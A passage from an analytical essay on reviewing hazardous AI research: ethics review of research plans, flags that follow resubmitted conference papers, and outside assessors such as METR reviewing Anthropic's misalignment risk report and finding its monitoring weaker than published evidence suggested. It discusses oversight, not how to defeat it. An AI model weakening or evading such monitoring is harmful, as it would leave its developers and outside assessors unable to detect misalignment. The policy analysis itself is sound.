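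In its first year, the Stanford panel reviewed 41 proposals, and dual use was among the concerns it raised most often. Of the researchers surveyed after going through the process, 58% said it had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to use it again. The closest figure for conference review is the 17% of flagged ICLR papers whose methods or procedures changed by the time they appeared elsewhere. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the Stanford researchers described their own projects, while outside readers compared versions of the ICLR papers. Still, people plausibly change a plan more readily than a finished study.

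An older experiment, described by Prunkl and colleagues, is less encouraging. A UK research funder asked nanoscience applicants to list possible environmental, health and societal impacts. Most listed minor risks such as laboratory safety, very few discussed environmental impacts, and none discussed future effects on society. In interviews, applicants said they had lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". Those who did better had brought in specialists from other fields. Early review therefore gives researchers time to act on a hazard, but it doesn't help them think of one unless somebody with relevant knowledge takes part.

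Nishi and colleagues propose that conferences review research plans as well as papers. Authors would submit their research early for an ethics check, and only those who did could later submit the full paper. There is some support from engineering for this timing. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite a report for the US Department of Defense which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development.

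Checking a plan for each of the 21,575 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2025 would take 4,315 readers, assuming one reader per plan and five plans per reader. The conference would need more readers for the plans of projects that never became papers. AI researchers also often change direction during a project. The vulnerability agent might have started as a harmless tool for explaining code, so the readers would have approved a quite different project. Requiring plans only for a few kinds of work, such as software that attacks computer systems, would be more practical.

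### Letting a flag follow the paper

Nishi and colleagues' less demanding proposal addresses the problem of authors resubmitting a flagged paper to another conference. Those authors would confidentially tell the new conference what kind of concern the paper had raised, and whether they had changed the research or disputed the flag. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess the concern. The new referees and area chair would not see the old review or scores, or learn where the paper had been submitted before.

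The extra work would be modest. About 74% of ICLR's flagged papers were rejected or withdrawn, so roughly 800 of the 1,100 papers flagged in 2026 might be submitted elsewhere. At five papers each, about 160 ethics reviewers could handle them, spread across all the conferences that received them.

Some authors would not disclose that an earlier conference had flagged their paper. Another conference could check ICLR's public records, but NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only if the authors agree, so conferences would have to share information privately. *Evolving Methods for Evaluating and Disseminating Computing Research* (2020) recommends greater use of software that detects overlapping submissions, and similar tools could match a paper to its earlier version even if the title had changed.

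False flags would follow papers too. About a third of the flags at NeurIPS in 2021 were apparently false, so it is important that the new referees don't learn about the flag. A more basic limit is that this system could only help with omissions that somebody had already reported, which is 200 papers out of 1,000 in the calculation above.

### Assessors inside AI companies

For company work that never reaches a conference, the closest equivalent to a peer reviewer is an outside assessor with access to the company. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend (misalignment).

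METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such damage. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Conference referees seem worst at finding this kind of gap, where an analysis exists but reaches a reassuring conclusion on weak grounds.

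Unlike any conference referee, METR had the main task of judging the analysis, and it saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A referee with only the public report could not have discovered this.

The companies set the terms of this access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, also from October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently on agreed subjects, though OpenAI can redact confidential information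 and ask for delays.

These terms cover what assessors may see and publish, but the companies still decide whether to release a model. METR's review also appeared about three months after the date Anthropic's claim applied to. It is therefore clearer that outside assessment has helped detect weak hazard analysis than that it has created a gate. A critical report could still influence a release through customers, governments or the company's own staff.

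The arrangements also depend on a few companies choosing to take part. A university team that builds a vulnerability-finding agent has no resident assessor. If the team also has no grant from a funder like Stanford's, a conference referee may be the first outsider to ask what criminals could do with the agent.
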